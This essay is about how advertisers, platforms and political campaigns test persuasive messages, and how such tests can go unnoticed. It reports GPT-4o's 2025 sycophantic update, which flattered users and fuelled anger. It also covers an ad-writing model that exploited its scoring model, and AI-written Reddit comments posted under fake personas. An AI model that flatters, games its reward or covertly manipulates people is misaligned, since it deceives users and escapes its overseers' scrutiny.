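### Tests on workers

Companies can use the same method to direct people at work. Uber instructs its drivers through an app. It also measures the quality of their driving through telemetry, an automatic record of how they drive, so it does not have to rely on passengers' opinions. In a randomised experiment, telling drivers how they had driven improved their later driving, especially among low performers. Drivers also improved after Uber warned them about low ratings, but this is weaker evidence that messages work, because some drivers would have improved after a bad week anyway.

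A company that manages its workers through an app can learn faster than most advertisers. It can be fairly sure that its messages arrive, it directly measures the behaviour it cares about, and it gets new data from every trip, whereas an online shop may get one purchase from a thousand visitors. But what the company learns about directing its workers may not help anyone else to direct them. Uber's drivers, for example, depend on the company for work, so they have good reason to take its messages seriously. A stranger who sent them the same messages would probably have less success.

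### Whether advertising pays

Most advertisers want profit, which is much harder to measure than clicks. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran on Yahoo between 2007 and 2011, at a total cost of $2.8 million. The researchers had better data than most advertisers get. They could compare people eligible to see the advertisements with a randomly chosen group who were not, and could link people to their purchases, including those in shops.

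In a typical campaign, the retailer spent 14 cents per person and kept half of each sale as profit before paying for the advertising. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Customers spent an average of $7 during the campaign, but most bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75, more than 200 times the increase the campaign needed.

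For an outcome in dollars, the sample-size rule becomes 16 times the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the difference. With a standard deviation of $75, detecting a 35-cent effect takes 16 × (75 / 0.35)², or about 735,000 people per group. This would show only that the advertisements had an effect. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents, so to show that it made a profit, the retailer has to detect the 7 cents above that. That takes about 18 million people per group.

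The actual experiments were usually too small, even though most reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Only three of the 25 could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return, and the median campaign would have had to be nine times larger to do so. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report a median confidence interval for the return of over 100 percentage points. A retailer whose best estimate was a 20% profit could hardly rule out a 30% loss or a 70% profit.

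Measuring an advertisement's effect without an experiment is even less reliable. In Lewis and Rao's example, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra buyer, so it pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000. But advertisers try to reach people who are already likely to buy. If the people who saw the advertisement were just one percentage point likelier to buy anyway, comparing them with people who didn't see it would show a difference 60 times as large as the effect the advertiser needs, even if the advertisement had no effect.

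Unlike a swindler, who goes broke if his method fails, a retailer can waste money on advertising for years without finding out. Lewis and Rao think this explains why similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on it. Their results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales may vary less relative to a campaign's effect. A retailer that cannot tell whether advertising is profitable may still be able to tell which of two advertisements gets more clicks. A persuader can therefore make fast progress on clicks but almost none on profit, even with the same people and messages.

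### When the platform picks the audience

Even the comparison of clicks can go wrong, because a platform such as Facebook tends to show each advertisement to the people its software predicts will respond to it. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, point out that this continues during a test. The platform decides at random which advertisement each user is eligible to see, but then selects different kinds of people from the two groups. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

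Their example is a landscaper who wants to know whether to advertise native-plant gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment. The platform may show the environmental ad mostly to nature lovers, who might like anything this landscaper does. If that ad gets more clicks, the landscaper can't tell whether the message or the audience caused the difference.

The better advertisement can even get the lower click rate. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 5% of nature lovers click on the beauty advertisement and 4% on the environmental one, while among everyone else the figures are 2% and 1%. The beauty advertisement is better with both groups. But if the platform shows it to an audience that is 20% nature lovers, and shows the environmental one to an audience that is 80% nature lovers, their overall click rates are 2.6% and 3.4%. Going by these rates, the landscaper would choose the wrong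 message for a billboard.

The problem is common. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms over about 12 weeks. They compared the audiences within each test on characteristics such as age and sex, and on the 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise each user. They found a statistically significant difference in 25% of these comparisons, whereas evenly matched audiences would differ in about 5% by chance. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, the figure was the expected 5%, because Meta puts both groups through the same selection and then withholds the advertisement from one of them.

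Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, and they defend divergent delivery as intentional. They argue that an advertiser who will keep using the platform wants to know which advertisement will do better there, with the platform choosing the audience as usual. This seems right, but the advertiser has then tested the message and the algorithm together, and cannot assume that the message will work as well in a letter or a speech.

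Careful testers can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of it in tests where both variants used the same recommended settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest standard. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments below an advertisement affect readers, describes some precautions. Its researchers gave each version the same budget, launched them all together, tried to show each person only one advertisement, and told the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking clicks.

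### Training a model on clicks

In ordinary A/B testing, a person writes the variants. Meta has used the results of old tests to train a language model to write them. Jiang and colleagues made about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their text and had at least 2,000 views each. They marked which text in each pair had the higher click rate, then trained a scoring model to predict this. On new pairs, the model was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

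The low score is partly due to chance in the data. If each view of two texts has a 3% chance of producing a click, and each text gets 2,000 views, their measured click rates will often differ by around half a percentage point. Many of the winners in the training data were therefore probably no better than the losers. Divergent delivery may have added to the errors, since two texts in the same advertisement did not necessarily reach the same kinds of people.

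The researchers then used the scoring model to train a fairly small language model (7 billion parameters). The language model wrote advertisements, the scoring model rated them, and the training made highly rated text more likely. After too much training, the ratings kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant, because the training favored text that the scoring model mistakenly rated highly. The researchers used a second scoring model and some human judges to help choose a version from before this went too far.

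For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one that imitated selected advertisements. Both models suggested wordings, and the advertisers decided which to use. Those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view, about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, luck would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

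This is good evidence that a machine can learn to write more clickable text from records of clicks. It doesn't show that the new text sold more. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train the model on purchases, but these were too rare. The model still depended on trial and error. Its training used about 5.5 million texts, which at 2,000 views each would amount to 11 billion views. The researchers didn't have to wait for these trials, because advertisers had already paid for them.

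The model had only one round of this training. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating it on click rates from the model's own advertisements, so that the model could try new kinds of text and follow changes in taste. Such a system could run the whole trial-and-error loop with little human help, but each round would still have to wait for people to respond. Hut and Masoero have since tried to shorten the wait by screening variants on language models prompted to act as particular customers before real customers see them.

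### Improving the wrong thing

Testers use clicks as a stand-in for the slower outcome that matters, because clicks are quick and easy to count and the two usually rise and fall together. But a tester who keeps selecting for clicks will eventually favour variants that get clicks without improving that outcome, and will count them as successes.

Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results during an experiment. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue rose too. The company judged its progress by both measures. People who couldn't find what they wanted probably searched again, and clicked on advertisements because the ordinary results were no use. A team that looked only at these figures would have kept the bug. How often users come back is a better measure, but it takes longer to change.

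OpenAI made a similar mistake with a real product in late April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably contributed because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

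Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Its automatic evaluations also looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

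The A/B test had correctly found that users liked the new model, but OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them, and none of its measures captured this well. The experts' doubts were a better guide. Human judgement had a poor record at Bing, but managers there had to guess how users would behave. OpenAI's testers had used the model themselves and noticed something the company wasn't measuring.

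People who want to influence others face this problem whenever the result they want takes a long time to appear. Someone who wants to change people's minds permanently can measure approval today, but may end up with messages that please people without changing their minds. Adding more users to the test would only measure approval more precisely.

### Results that expire

The effect of a message can change after it has been measured, unlike the mass of an electron. People get tired of messages, and Lewis and Rao note that advertisers keep campaigns short and change their content so that people don't start to ignore it. Competitors also copy a successful advertisement, which makes it less distinctive, and the news can make last month's best appeal look tasteless.

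Newness can also distort a test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that people used to an old design may do worse with a new one at first, so a short test can reject a change that would have helped in the long run. A short test can also favor a change whose benefit won't last, if people click on it only because they haven't seen it before. Longer tests reduce both problems but leave less time to use the result.

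This matters most where learning is already slow. In the purchase example, a shop with 100,000 new visitors a day needs 32 days to find out which of two pages sells more. If it sells Christmas decorations and its season lasts two months, the test takes up more than half the season. Next year its visitors, products and competitors will be different, so it may have to run the test again.

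## How political campaigns test their messages

A candidate may give much the same speech several times a day. If few people laugh at a joke in the morning, the candidate can drop it by the afternoon, and a line that gets people to their feet will probably stay in until election day. Candidates can learn quickly this way because a crowd responds within seconds. But applause is a poor measure of how the electorate will vote. Most people at a rally already support the candidate, and a line that delights them may put off undecided voters who stayed at home. Crowds also differ, so a line may do well in one town only because the audience there was livelier.

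Checking a message against the election result is harder still. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* points out that nobody can run two campaigns, one real and one a control, and that no candidate will stop advertising on television to find out whether it works. But campaigns can run randomised experiments on smaller parts of their work, and fundraising emails are among the easiest to test.

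### Obama's fundraising emails

Barack Obama's 2012 campaign raised $690 million online, mostly through emails. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), about 20 writers produced competing drafts and subject lines, and the campaign often tested as many as 18 variants before sending the winner to tens of millions of people. MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing* reports that on one day in October, the campaign divided its mailing list into 166 segments and ran A/B tests in 84 of them.

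In June 2012 the subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 other variants and raised more than $2.6 million. The Daily Dot reports 12 subject lines and a forecast of $2.54 million for the winner. Both accounts could be right if some subject lines went out with more than one draft of the email.

The campaign's writers, analysts and managers regularly bet on which email variants would do best and worst. Amelia Showalter, who directed its digital analytics, recalled that "we were so bad at predicting what would win" that the bets strengthened the case for testing. Ugly formatting, such as giant fonts and plain links instead of handsome "Donate" buttons, kept winning, so the team tried to make the emails even uglier and came up with yellow highlighting.

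This is a recollection, with no tally of the bets, and the task was hard. Picking one of 18 variants at random would be right about 6% of the time, so a judge three times as good as chance would still lose five bets out of six. The surprises about formatting are stronger evidence, because the results kept going the same way and still surprised the staff.

Winning techniques also lost their effect over time. Mild swearing got a lot of clicks until the novelty faded, and then the team had to test again. All this took a lot of labour. Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* says the digital department grew from a handful of people in spring 2011 to more than 200.

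Emails suited testing unusually well because the campaign wanted money and could count it directly. But most recipients had chosen to give the campaign their addresses. An email that persuades a supporter to give $20 may have no effect on a voter leaning towards the other side. Issenberg (2012) described the same campaign using experiments to choose its advertisements, which needed a different kind of test.

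### The Swayable archive

Most campaigns keep their tests secret. The largest exception is an archive from Swayable, a company that tests video advertisements for American campaigns, nearly all Democratic or otherwise left-leaning. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses all 146 of the archive's experiments on advertisements for or against a candidate from the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments tested 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns on over 500,000 respondents.

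Each test was a survey experiment. Swayable recruited people online and randomly showed them either one of the campaign's advertisements or, for comparison, a public service video on an unrelated topic, such as texting while driving. Swayable then asked them how likely they were to vote for the candidate on a scale from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to 100 points.

On average, an advertisement moved people 2.3 points towards the candidate in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Nearly everyone is already familiar with a presidential candidate, which may be why the effect was smallest in that race.

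Some advertisements worked better than others, but the true differences were smaller than the measured ones, because luck would produce differences even among equally good advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much variation luck should produce and attributed the rest to the advertisements. The true effects had a standard deviation of roughly half the average effect. In 2018, for example, the average was 2.27 points and the standard deviation 1.42, so about one advertisement in six had a true effect above 3.7 points and about one in six had a true effect below 0.9.

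Three of the eight researchers work for Swayable and a fourth used to. The company sells tests, so it benefits from a finding that advertisements differ in effectiveness. But the academics were free to publish whatever they found, and the archive includes the tests that came out badly. For both reasons, the archive is better evidence than results that campaigns chose to release.

### Theories that fail at the next election

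A campaign would not need to test if it knew what makes an advertisement persuasive. Political scientists and consultants have many theories. Some say attacks work better than praise, or that voters trust ordinary people more than politicians. Others recommend new facts, anger, or an explicit request to vote. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate advertisements on these and other features, then checked whether the features predicted the advertisements' effects.

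A feature predicted the effect consistently in only one of 39 comparisons across elections. Pushier advertisements, which tell viewers more forcefully what to think or do, made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races. This pattern did not hold for how people intended to vote, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy. Other features that were associated with strong effects in 2018 no longer were in 2020. Together, the main theories explained at most about a third of the variation, and in some settings none.

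One reason may be that an advertisement's effect depends partly on what it responds to. Advertising a candidate's experience may be worthwhile just after an opponent has attacked it, and a waste of money otherwise. The researchers also had only the advertisements that campaigns had decided to make. If consultants already use anger where it suits the race and avoid it elsewhere, angry advertisements will do about as well as calm ones on average, and comparing the two won't reveal the consultants' skill. Practitioners might also recognise a good advertisement without being able to say what makes it good.

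Still, a persuader who hoped to work out the answer by reading would have learned little of use for 2020 from every 2018 test for these features, even though the country and the two parties were the same. Results seem to last longer within one election. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested some advertisements in several weeks of the 2016 presidential race and found that each worked about equally well whenever they showed it.

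That study consisted of 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people. The average effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect varied little with whether an advertisement attacked or praised a candidate, who paid for it, which party the viewer supported, or whether the viewer lived in a battleground state. The researchers concluded that the effects are small in particular circumstances as well as on average.

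The apparent conflict with the Swayable results arises mostly because Coppock and colleagues' groups were too small to reveal small differences between advertisements. In a typical week they divided 1,000 people into four groups of 250. With groups that size, chance alone makes the gap between two groups vary by around 4.5 points on a yes-or-no question, before any adjustment for party and similar characteristics. That is too much variation to detect a difference of half a point. Both studies are consistent with advertisements that differ a little, and both are strong evidence against an advertisement that wins over a tenth of its viewers.

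Small experiments can also lead people to false theories. According to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the most successful single test raised a candidate's rating by 0.43 on a five-point scale, nearly nine times the average. If the researchers had published only their few striking results, readers would have looked for what made those advertisements work, when the results were probably mostly luck.

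### Choosing the best of five

Suppose a campaign makes five advertisements, tests them and runs the one that scores highest. How much better will it do than a campaign that picks one at random? If true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain is

gain = 1.163 × *t* × √(*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²))

where *t* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *s* is the typical measurement error, both in points. The best of five random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, which is where the first number comes from. The square root is the correlation between measured and true effects. It equals 1 if the test has no error and falls towards 0 as error swamps the real differences.

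With the 2018 figures and no error, the gain is 1.163 × 1.42, or 1.65 points. The average advertisement gained 2.27 points, so the chosen one is 73% more persuasive than average. In the 2020 presidential race, *t* was only 0.34. With an error of one point, the square root is 0.32 and the gain is 0.13 points, or 15% of the average advertisement's 0.85.

| Setting | Average effect | True spread (*t*) | Gain with no error | Gain with 1-point error | Gain with 2-point error |
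|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 73% | 59% | 42% |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 46% | 20% | 11% |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 47% | 15% | 8% |

On a yes-or-no question that splits voters evenly, reducing the error to two points requires about 625 respondents per advertisement, and reducing it to one point requires 2,500. The Swayable experiments averaged about 3,400 respondents and four advertisements each, or about 650 people per group. They used a finer scale than yes-or-no and adjusted for respondents' party and other traits, which would have brought the error below two points, but probably not close to zero. So testing helps most when advertisements differ a lot, as they did in 2018, and a presidential campaign that runs a small test is choosing largely by luck.

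The campaign is also likely to overestimate the effect of the message it chooses. In the presidential example with a one-point error, the winning message will score about 2.1 points on average, while its true effect averages just under 1. The same applies to any winner out of 18 emails.

### Testing multiplies money

Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much testing is worth to a Senate campaign. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per respondent to test, and that ordinary television advertising wins one net vote for every $200. They found that a campaign does best by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives if advertisements vary in effectiveness as much as those in the archive, but nothing on this if they hardly vary.

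Testing mainly benefits well-funded campaigns. In the simulations, a campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 or so it would have won anyway. A campaign with $5 million gained 15,197 votes from testing, nearly ten times as many, on top of 25,000.

The reason is that a test costs the same however often the winning advertisement airs. In the example of the five presidential advertisements, with 2,500 respondents each, the four extra advertisements cost $60,000 and the respondents cost $31,250. This leaves the campaign $91,250 less for airtime, but each remaining dollar is 15% more effective. Overall, a campaign with $5 million gains about 13% and one with $1 million gains about 4%. A campaign with $500,000 loses 6%, because the test uses nearly a fifth of its budget. A smaller test would cost less but pick the best advertisement less accurately. The researchers'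 own simulations show larger gains, partly because they assume that advertisements vary by 51% of the average, rather than the presidential figure of 40%, and partly because they let each campaign choose the most profitable size of test.

So testing does not let a clever but poor campaign beat a rich one. Even a perfect test of which advertisement is best helps a campaign only if it can pay to show that advertisement, and a rich campaign can show it to more people.

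AI may be lowering the first of these costs. An activist quoted in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) says a skilled user can now make a network-quality commercial in a couple of hours. Making and testing one more advertisement costs $21,250 at the prices above. Free production would remove about 70% of that, but the rest pays for human respondents. If the campaign tested 20 free advertisements instead of five, its gain in the presidential example would rise from 15% to about 24%, but it would need 50,000 respondents, costing $125,000. As advertisements become cheaper to make, testing them becomes the main expense, much as Kelly would expect.

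### Whether survey effects reach the ballot

All of these gains are percentages of an effect measured minutes after people watched a video. If the advertisements have no effect on actual votes, choosing one that is 73% better gains no votes.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that the best estimate of how much campaign contact persuades voters is zero. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones of their own. In the existing experiments, real campaigns had contacted voters by mail, telephone, advertisement or a knock on the door. In those experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded an average of 0.13% of voters, or about one in 800. On the most optimistic reading of the data, it persuaded one in 175.

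Their own experiments tested doorstep conversations, which they expected to persuade more than a leaflet would. Voters first joined what looked like a general opinion survey. Canvassers then visited them with either a political message or an unrelated one, and later surveys compared the two groups. Near the 2016 election the average effect was again about zero. The canvassers were competent, since the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary the year before.

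Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between general elections and primaries to party labels. In a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and by the autumn they have heard both sides' arguments. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have less to go on and a message can sway them more. Ballot measures have no party labels, and messages about them moved votes by about three percentage points.

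Early contact with voters can win support that later fades. In Ohio, doorstep visits in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by around six points, but the effect had vanished by election day. When the same organisation made the same kind of visit close to the election, it had no effect even at first. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, had a clear effect that disappeared within a week. A campaign that tests its messages in the spring may therefore get accurate results that no longer apply by election day.

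These results do not rule out that advertising wins some votes. Kalla and Broockman had only two experiments on television advertisements from the last two months of a general election and two on online advertisements, and they admit that their evidence on both is thin. Even an effect near zero could decide a close race. At $200 a vote, a $5 million campaign in a state with five million voters would win 25,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which is just inside the range their data allow. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a randomised field experiment with digital advertisements that people saw over 1.1 million times. They measured the effect by the actual vote in each precinct and also found it was close to zero.

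With effects this small, it is nearly impossible to find better advertisements by measuring votes. Suppose the average advertisement moves 0.13% of voters and a better one moves 50% more. By the usual rule for sample sizes, detecting the difference would take about 9.5 million voters per advertisement, more than most states have. So campaigns test advertisements in surveys and assume that the one that does best there will also win more votes. Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this assumption for a large set of advertisements.

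Campaigns have some reason to trust survey tests of their advertisements. In other fields, the messages that do best in surveys also tend to have the most effect on behaviour, and when researchers retested some policy advertisements after six months, the better ones were usually still better. But a survey taken straight after viewing could pick the wrong advertisement if a striking one's effect fades within days and a duller one's lasts. Survey tests probably rank advertisements better than chance, but how many extra votes this gains a campaign is unknown.

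Trial and error may be more useful for helping campaigns choose whom to talk to. Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation used its early experiments to find groups of voters who had responded, then sent its canvassers to similar people in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign. This probably won some votes in Ohio, though the evidence is weaker because the organisation did not choose at random whom to visit then. The approach also required large experiments during the same election, which only a well-funded group could afford.

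### The 2026 midterms

The public evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 is mostly about polls and new tools, and hardly any of it comes from randomised tests. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding those companies to account. Only two advertisements mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group says campaigns test a message carefully before they spend heavily on it, and considers it decisive that so many reached the same conclusion. But it gives no test results, and the campaigns may have copied the theme from others in their party instead of reaching the conclusion separately.

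The Axios article *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes one of these efforts as a test of voters' anxiety about AI. A group called Tomorrow Together planned to spend $4 million attacking four House Republicans for a vote to block state AI laws. It chose the attack because polls showed that the issue worried voters in those districts and that they trusted Democrats more on it, by seven to ten points. But polls of what voters already think don't show whether an ad will change anything, since voters who trust Democrats on AI may already be voting for them. The article mentions no comparison group, and without one Tomorrow Together could not tell from the results in four districts whether its money had made any difference.

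The same goes for failures, because a lost election is one result with hundreds of possible causes. Strategists who learn from it are in the same position as the swindler with a run of bad luck. The Republicans lost badly, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports Republican strategists saying that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertisements and have much left to try. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in AI-made fake videos, won a Senate seat in Texas, but his margin might have been larger or smaller without the videos.

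Some campaigns tried to avoid testing their messages on people. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) says Republican consultants used a company called Aaru, which simulates groups of voters to predict how real ones will respond to an advertisement. Users called it much faster and cheaper than polling. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Greenwood acknowledges that such simulations make some useful predictions but warns that simulated voters differ fundamentally from people.

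CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaign chatbots that hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, record what those voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, who calls himself "pretty against AI" and found using it probably the hardest decision of his campaign. A campaign could use such a chatbot to send several thousand voters one of two opening messages at random and have their replies by evening, which a candidate giving speeches could not do. But the replies would come only from people willing to text with a machine, and the campaign would still have to guess how many of them went on to vote as they said they would.

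## Whether experiments on people can go unnoticed

A voter who gets a text from a campaign's chatbot can't tell that other voters got a different opening message. The same is true of nearly every A/B test, because each person sees only what their own group gets. Experimenters therefore usually don't need to do anything to hide a test from the people in it. But the platform (the company whose website or app carries the test), journalists, rivals or regulators may still notice it.

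The table covers four well-known cases. None of the experimenters told people beforehand that they would be in an experiment.

| Experiment | Size | When it ran | What the platform knew | When the results became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's voter message | 61 million people | 2 November 2010 | Facebook ran it | September 2012 |
| Facebook's emotion study | 689,003 people | 11–18 January 2012 | Facebook ran it | June 2014 |
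| LinkedIn's contact suggestions | Over 20 million people | 2015 and 2019 | LinkedIn ran it | September 2022 |
| AI comments on Reddit | Comments on 1,061 posts | From November 2024 | Reddit removed many of the accounts but did not know about the experiment | April 2025 |

In all four cases, the public found out because the experimenters disclosed what they had done. No user, journalist or regulator caught them first.

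### Platforms testing their own users

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Another 611,000 people got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues checked 6.3 million users against public voting records (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012). The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, a difference that luck would produce about 2% of the time. Without the pictures, the message had no measurable effect. The researchers estimate that Facebook added 340,000 votes in total, most of them from close friends of the people who saw the message.

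National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* says that users took part "unwittingly", although the message was visible. Users could not tell that 1% of them were getting no message, or that researchers would look up who had voted. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) reports a second experiment, on 120 million users, at the 2012 elections.

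The emotion study was harder to notice. For a week, Facebook left some posts containing positive words out of one group's news feeds, and some posts containing negative words out of another's. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand. People would hardly notice such a small change in their own writing. The missing posts would also be hard to notice, because Facebook's software was already choosing which of their friends' posts to show them.

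In an experiment, LinkedIn varied how often its "People You May Know" feature suggested close or distant contacts. According to a 2022 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, people who got more suggestions of moderately distant contacts were twice as likely to find jobs at those contacts' companies as people who got more suggestions of close ones. Members who lost out could not easily have known, because they never saw the suggestions they missed.

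LinkedIn's privacy policy mentioned research but did not explicitly say that the company might experiment on its members. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement, put nobody at a disadvantage, and done the research "without any experimentation on members". That last claim is hard to reconcile with a published study that counted over 4 million "experimental subjects" in 2015 alone. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* objects that none of these people knew about the experiment or consented to it.

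A platform can keep such tests quiet because it doesn't need outside help to control what people see and record what they do next. Facebook's trouble over the emotion study came after publication, when critics accused the company of exploiting people's moods. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, worried that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out, but noted that, as a private company, it had no obligation to follow the American rules that protect research subjects. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, did not review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

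A company that wants to avoid a similar backlash can ask for consent next time or stop publishing. Not publishing is easier, so the lack of more recent papers like these would be poor evidence that platforms have stopped such experiments. The Otago Daily Times' *Ghost in the machine?* (2026) reports a claim that TikTok used a "placebo" safety feature in an experiment.

### AI comments on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from fake accounts. The supposed owners of these accounts included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the total at 1,783 comments.

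*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' anonymous draft, describes three kinds of AI comment. Comments based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time, and those that also used guesses about the poster's age, politics and other traits earned one 18% of the time. Comments from a model trained on past delta-winning comments earned one 9% of the time, and human comments did so about 3% of the time.

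The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three kinds of AI comment, but not between AI and human commenters. They also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because the posters later deleted them. If people who were not persuaded deleted their posts more often, the true success rates were lower than those reported. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that some of the posters may themselves have been AI.

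According to the draft, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, even though more than four in five comments of each kind failed to earn a delta. This is some evidence against the idea that failed trials give an experimenter away. About 97% of human comments on the forum also fail, so these failures probably didn't stand out.

Reddit noticed more of an experiment with secret AI bots than its users did. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. The remaining 13 posted 10 to 15 times a day, on a forum with about 7,000 posts a day. If that rate is for all 13 together, as the total number of comments suggests, they wrote about 0.2% of the posts.

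Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, as saying that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts". But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over. Both can be true, because a platform can remove a suspicious account without finding out that it belongs to an experiment.

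The researchers ended the secrecy by telling the forum's moderators, as they had planned from the start. The moderators told users on 26 April 2025. They said they would have refused permission if asked, and they complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher got a formal warning, but the university at first defended the value of the findings.

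Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers first defended the study, then apologised and decided not to publish it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules and tell participants as much as possible, but its advice was not binding. Reddit has since improved its automatic detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, so similar experiments may be harder to carry out.

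An earlier deception on Reddit came to light in much the same way. Researchers at Thinkst, a consulting firm, used fake accounts to manipulate votes on several forums, then posted an apology. Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts* says users might never have learned the details without the apology.

### What an outsider has to reveal

How well an outsider can hide a test of messages from the company that carries them depends a lot on the channel. On a platform, the outsider must rely on things the platform controls. The platform can close fake accounts, as Reddit did. An advertiser doesn't need fake accounts but has to pay, and the platform sees every variant and result. An outsider who asks permission may be refused. A charity that mails two versions of a letter avoids these problems because the postal service doesn't open the letters to compare them.

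Public archives of advertisements let outsiders see part of what an advertiser is doing. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish one. Each entry must show the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria for choosing its audience and how many people it reached. The entry must stay up for a year after the advertisement last appears.

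A reader who finds ten nearly identical advertisements from one firm in an advertising archive can guess that the firm is testing them. The archive doesn't show how many people clicked or bought anything, but if nine of the ten soon disappear and one runs for months, that one probably did best. Competitors can then copy it without paying for the test. The archive reveals much less about persuasion outside advertising, such as private messages or ordinary posts from fake accounts.

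Separate EU rules, which mostly took effect in October 2025, require political advertisements to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU around the same time. This made it harder for campaigns there to test messages through paid advertisements, but it also left fewer political advertisements in the archives to inspect.

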